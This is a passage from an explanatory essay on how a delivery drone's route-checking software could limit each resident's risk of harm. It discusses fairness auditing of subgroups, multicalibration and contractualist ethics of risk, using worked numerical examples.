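| Upper bound | The same, though we refuse some flights that respect the limit | The same people, and anyone who needed a refused flight |
| Representative person | In our model, a typical person's risk is at most p at every location | People who are unusually easy to injure |
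| Group average | In our model, the average risk in each group is at most p | The most exposed members of a group |
| Simulated flights | With 95% confidence, every resident's risk in our model is at most p | People threatened by an accident that never came up in the simulation |
| Sampled residents | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of residents are above p | Up to 100 people in the town |
| Threshold at each step | No single step carries a risk above p | People whom many steps endanger, one after another |
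| Runtime monitor | So far, our records show no sign of a risk above p | The first person harmed |

The words "with 95% confidence" describe how often the check catches an unsafe route, not how likely an approved route is to be safe. Suppose a planner proposes 100 routes that break the limit for every five that respect it. If the check wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe routes and approves all the safe ones, half of the approved routes are unsafe. Anna cares about the routes the drone flies, so she would also need to know how often the planner proposes safe ones.

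### Who the errors fall on

When a check is right about 99.9% of residents, its errors usually fall on people who are unusual in some way. An operator might defend the check by saying that anyone could be in the other 0.1%, but that defense would be fair only if the errors fell at random.

One reason is a lack of data. If each of five independent traits occurs in one resident in ten, only about one person in a town of 100,000 has all five. If 50,000 people have one harm-free record each, the earlier formula shows with 95% confidence that their average risk is below 0.006%. For a group of 50 people with one harm-free record each, it shows only that the average is below about 6%.

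More data would not solve everything. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) lists four ways a rule that works well on average can fail for a particular person, and all four could affect the drone's injury model. The crash data may contain few wheelchair users. The formula may be too simple to capture how age and bone density interact. The data may come from a town with sturdier roofs. The model may have no record of the heart condition that makes a minor injury fatal for one resident. Adding more detail about each person can also make the estimates less reliable, because the more closely the software describes Anna, the fewer past cases resemble her.

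*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point where the statistical uncertainty about a group exceeds the difference an audit is trying to measure. Suppose a system harms 5% of people overall but 10% of a certain group. If the group has 40 members and four are harmed, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 3% to 24%, so the difference could be due to chance. With 4,000 members and 400 harmed, the interval runs from about 9% to 11%. The paper's measure counts only the part of a difference that chance can't explain. It gives the large group a score of about four percentage points and the small group a score of zero, although the system harms 10% of each.

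There are good reasons to design an audit this way. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that audits that ignore estimation error both raise false alarms and miss real harms. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) handles sparse data by including the groups defined by a single trait and, among combined groups, only the large ones. But these methods act on a difference only if there is enough evidence for it, whereas a sound check approves an action only if the evidence rules out a risk above the limit. With a limit of 10%, the group of 40 would pass the audit but fail the check, because its rate could be as high as 24%.

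### Auditing combinations of traits

Even with plenty of data, an audit can miss a group because nobody thought to check it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with two traits, race and gender. Half the population is black and half is white, and half of each race are women. A system approves every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man. An audit of race alone or gender alone finds nothing wrong, because the system approves 50% of each race and each gender.

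The same thing can happen with risk. Say the drone makes a daily round, flying over the east side of town in the evening and the west side during the day. It endangers the people who are at home when it passes, who are day workers in the east and night workers in the west. Each of them has a risk of 1.8 in a million per round, and everyone else has none. If the four combinations of side and shift are equally common, the average risk is 0.9 in a million for the east, the west, day workers and night workers. All four averages are within a limit of one in a million, but half the residents have a risk above it.

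The obvious remedy is to audit the combinations too. However, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out, their number grows exponentially with the number of traits, and each contains few people. Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by weighting each group by its size:

share of the population in the group × difference between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

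If γ is 1%, the rate for a group with half the population may differ from the overall rate by up to two percentage points, and the rate for a group with 2% of the population may differ by up to 50. No treatment of a group smaller than 1% of the population can violate the rule. In the drone's town, that exempts any group of fewer than 1,000 people. The rule would cover a single resident only if γ were below one in 100,000. The number of records needed grows roughly with 1/γ², so the audit would then need on the order of ten billion.

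Kearns and colleagues also show that searching the groups is hard, by turning the audit into a prediction problem. In the example above, someone who guesses that the system approves everyone except black women is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In general, when a system approves half of all people, an unfairly treated group can be used to predict the system's decisions better than chance, and a good enough prediction rule can be used to find an unfairly treated group. Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case, even if each group is defined by a simple list of traits.

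*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing remains hard even when traits follow a normal distribution and each group consists of everyone whose weighted score is above some cutoff. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend this to a cutoff of zero. Every group then contains exactly half the population, so small groups can't be the cause of the difficulty. With d traits, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a group whose unfairness is even 1/d or 1/d² of the worst group's. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

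In practice, ordinary learning methods can often find unfairly treated groups. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 traits. They trained systems whose false positive rates were approximately equal across the groups this search could find. Such searches seem worth doing, since *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods frequently pass tests on single traits while substantially violating fairness for groups defined by combinations of traits. Anyone can confirm that a group found by the search has too high a risk by calculating the group's average, but a search that finds no such group may have missed one.

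### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a compromise between rules about groups and rules about individuals. A risk forecast is calibrated if the people to whom it assigns a risk v have an average true risk of v. This is a weak requirement. In the earlier village, where all the risk falls on ten of the 200 residents, a forecast of 0.25 in a million for everybody is calibrated but far too low for those ten, whose true risk is five in a million.

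Multicalibration requires the forecast to be calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap. For every group S and every forecast value v:

| v − average true risk of the members of S with forecast v | ≤ α

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any forecast.
2. Look for a group and a forecast value for which the average is wrong by more than α.
3. Shift the forecasts for those people towards the correct average.
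4. Repeat until there are no such errors left.

If the list includes the people at the dangerous end of the village and α is small enough, the algorithm raises their forecast to about five in a million. The drone's software then rejects the route. Multicalibration can make the numbers used in a per-person check more accurate, but it does not limit anyone's risk by itself.

The guarantee covers only groups that the chosen rules define and that make up at least a set fraction of the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Their algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of groups, and they prove that a much faster method that worked for any list of groups would solve weak agnostic learning.

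*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how much data multicalibration needs in the worst case. For an average error of ε, ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε² cases, and multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the list of groups grows as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 1% takes 10,000 cases for ordinary calibration and a million for multicalibration. The error measure weights each group's error by the group's size, so with ε at 1%, a group with less than 1% of the population can't cause a violation.

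These rates are a poor guide to very rare harms because small groups, like a runtime monitor, provide too little data. Even if the ten villagers' records were pooled, it would take about 300 years of harm-free flights to show that their average risk is within the limit.

Multicalibration does work at scale for more common events. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. Engineers often struggle to say which groups need protection, so they list only the relevant traits, and decision trees search for combinations where the forecasts are wrong. Across more than 120 models, the method reduced the standard calibration error in 86% of cases.

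The method's safeguard against reacting to chance would be a problem for the drone. The method corrects a group's forecasts separately only if the sum of f × (1 − f) over its members is large enough, where f is each person's forecast. If the required sum were 1, four people with forecasts of 50% would be enough. With forecasts of one in a million, the group would need about a million people, ten times the population of the town.

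### Claims that belong to one person

Suppose Anna is one of the residents whose risk a sampling check failed to limit. The operator can tell her that 99.9% of residents are within the limit, but she is not one of them. Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a rule based on data. In their view, a decision-maker should take care to make sure such a rule doesn't fit a person badly before using it to justify harming them, and should take more care when the possible harm is greater. Even the best available forecast may not be enough. In their example, a model predicts that a newborn will commit murder. Even if the model used everything anyone could know at birth, the prediction would be far too uncertain to justify confining the child for life.

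Contractualism, the moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, gives this idea a philosophical basis. It holds that an act is right only if one can justify it to each person, and it does not let small complaints from many people add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies the theory to risk by discounting each complaint by the probability of harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

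- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and fails for 1,000 children whose names are known.

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to the same expected number of deaths. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, because Vaccine 2 is the better gamble for each child, but prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because nobody could justify Vaccine 3 to the 1,000. The same reasoning favors the drone's Route A, which spreads a tiny risk across the whole town, over Route B, which gives one occupant a 1% risk.

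But this argument depends on what the operator knows. If the operator knows only that Route B passes low over one house with a single occupant, each of the 100,000 residents has a one-in-100,000 chance of being that occupant. Each resident's risk is then one in ten million, well within the limit. If the operator looks up the address and finds that Anna lives there, her risk is 1% and the route fails, so an operator could meet the limit by not looking up the address.

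Rüger makes a similar objection using a case with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving 25 people slightly but permanently disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25/26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain shoots at the weak one. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, this gives each hostage an expected 9.62, compared with 9.52 if he shoots at the strong ones. On Frick's view, we then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger doesn't understand why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

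*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what the decision-maker knows. This would stop the operator from benefiting from ignorance, but the objective probability of an event is often unclear. It is more practical to treat the operator as knowing whatever it could find out with reasonable effort. Frick allows for "justifiable limits on the resources" that we must spend on learning about each case. Looking up who lives under a low flight path takes little effort, so Route B would fail. An operator whose check can't examine 100,000 people in half a second has a better excuse, but a weaker one if it could have prepared a risk map overnight.

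Contractualism also gives less support to a fixed limit than it may seem to, because it compares people's complaints with one another. In the earlier example of the defibrillator drone, the patient's complaint against canceling the flight is far stronger than a resident's complaint against a risk of two in a million. Frick's view would therefore allow the flight, even though the per-person limit would forbid it. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) also argues that some people could reasonably reject any particular threshold, because people differ in how much risk they accept.

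Some contractualists judge a policy by the harm that results, without discounting that harm by its probability. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and get no benefit from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. On the undiscounted view, air travel seems wrong, because someone will almost certainly be severely injured. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when the expected number of victims is about one. If every resident's risk is at the limit, a single drone flight has 0.1 expected deaths and a year of 1,000 flights has 100. The undiscounted view might therefore allow each flight but forbid the year's flying.

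Endörfer would allow some risky activities on condition that victims receive compensation. He objects that Frick's approach can justify only compensation discounted by the probability of injury. A farmer who had a one-in-a-million risk of losing an arm worth, say, a million dollars to him would receive one dollar if he lost it. Full compensation would offer more than a statistic to people whom an approximate guarantee leaves out. It can help someone with a broken leg if someone can trace the injury to the drone, but it can't help a person who dies. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, combines the two views by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

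### Weaker rules that someone can enforce

The opposite view is that a limit nobody can check protects no one, so enforcing a weaker rule is better. Kearns and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that auditors can check rules about groups without making assumptions about the population, while rules about individuals seem to need more assumptions. Under the American launch limit, for example, operators check the risk to a typical person at each location and clear people out of dangerous areas as a result.

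On the drone's routes, even the people such a rule neglects can benefit from it. A map based on typical people may leave a frail resident with a risk of 2.5 in a million. If the operator instead had a stricter limit but ignored it for lack of time to check it, the same resident might face the 1% risk of Route B.

Operators can enforce a strict limit by using upper bounds on each resident's risk and treating an unfinished check as a failed one, so they don't have to ignore the limit or adopt a weaker one. Both methods preserve the guarantee for every resident, but they cause operators to refuse more routes that actually meet the limit. This puts the burden on people waiting for deliveries instead of people under the route, which is usually better for ordinary parcels.

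How a rule is weakened also matters. One rule might allow anyone's risk to be up to five times the limit, while another keeps 99.9% of residents within the limit but sets no ceiling for the rest. The first protects Anna better because it excludes Route B, although the second sounds stricter. A sampling check would almost always approve that route, even if the operator enforced the check diligently.

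### Strict limits for grave harms only

A third option is to keep the strict limit for death and serious injury and use averages for lesser harms such as noise. American courts make a similar distinction in sentencing. As Cen and Raghavan recount, the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a death sentence could not be mandatory, because so grave a penalty requires considering the individual offender. Mandatory minimum sentences remained in use for many other crimes.

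Philosophers have defended related views, including partial aggregation, which Francis discusses. On this view, a serious harm outweighs any number of trivial harms, but many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh it. In the drone case, preventing late parcels could not justify giving Anna a 1% risk of death, however many parcels were involved, but preventing many broken legs might.

Totals can matter for grave harms too. In another of Frick's examples, a mine's owner can either rescue one trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save 20, and Frick accepts that other moral principles must then supplement his theory. Rüger replies that a theory that needs supplementing whenever it gives the wrong answer is not worth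 much. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds the same tension between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk in public health. This is another reason to set a collective limit alongside the strict one.

Applying the strict limit only to grave harms saves little computation, because checking for grave harms takes nearly all of it. With 95% confidence for the whole town, checking that nobody has more than a 1% chance of a minor harm takes about 1,450 simulated flights, while checking a one-in-a-million limit on death takes 14.5 million. The main benefit is fewer false refusals, since a route no longer fails because it is noisy for one household.

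Small harms can also become grave when they repeatedly affect the same person. If the drone passes Anna's bedroom window at three o'clock every morning for a year, the town's average noise level hardly changes, but the loss of sleep may damage her health. That damage would have to count as a grave harm under the strict limit, so applying the limit requires a record of what each resident has already suffered.
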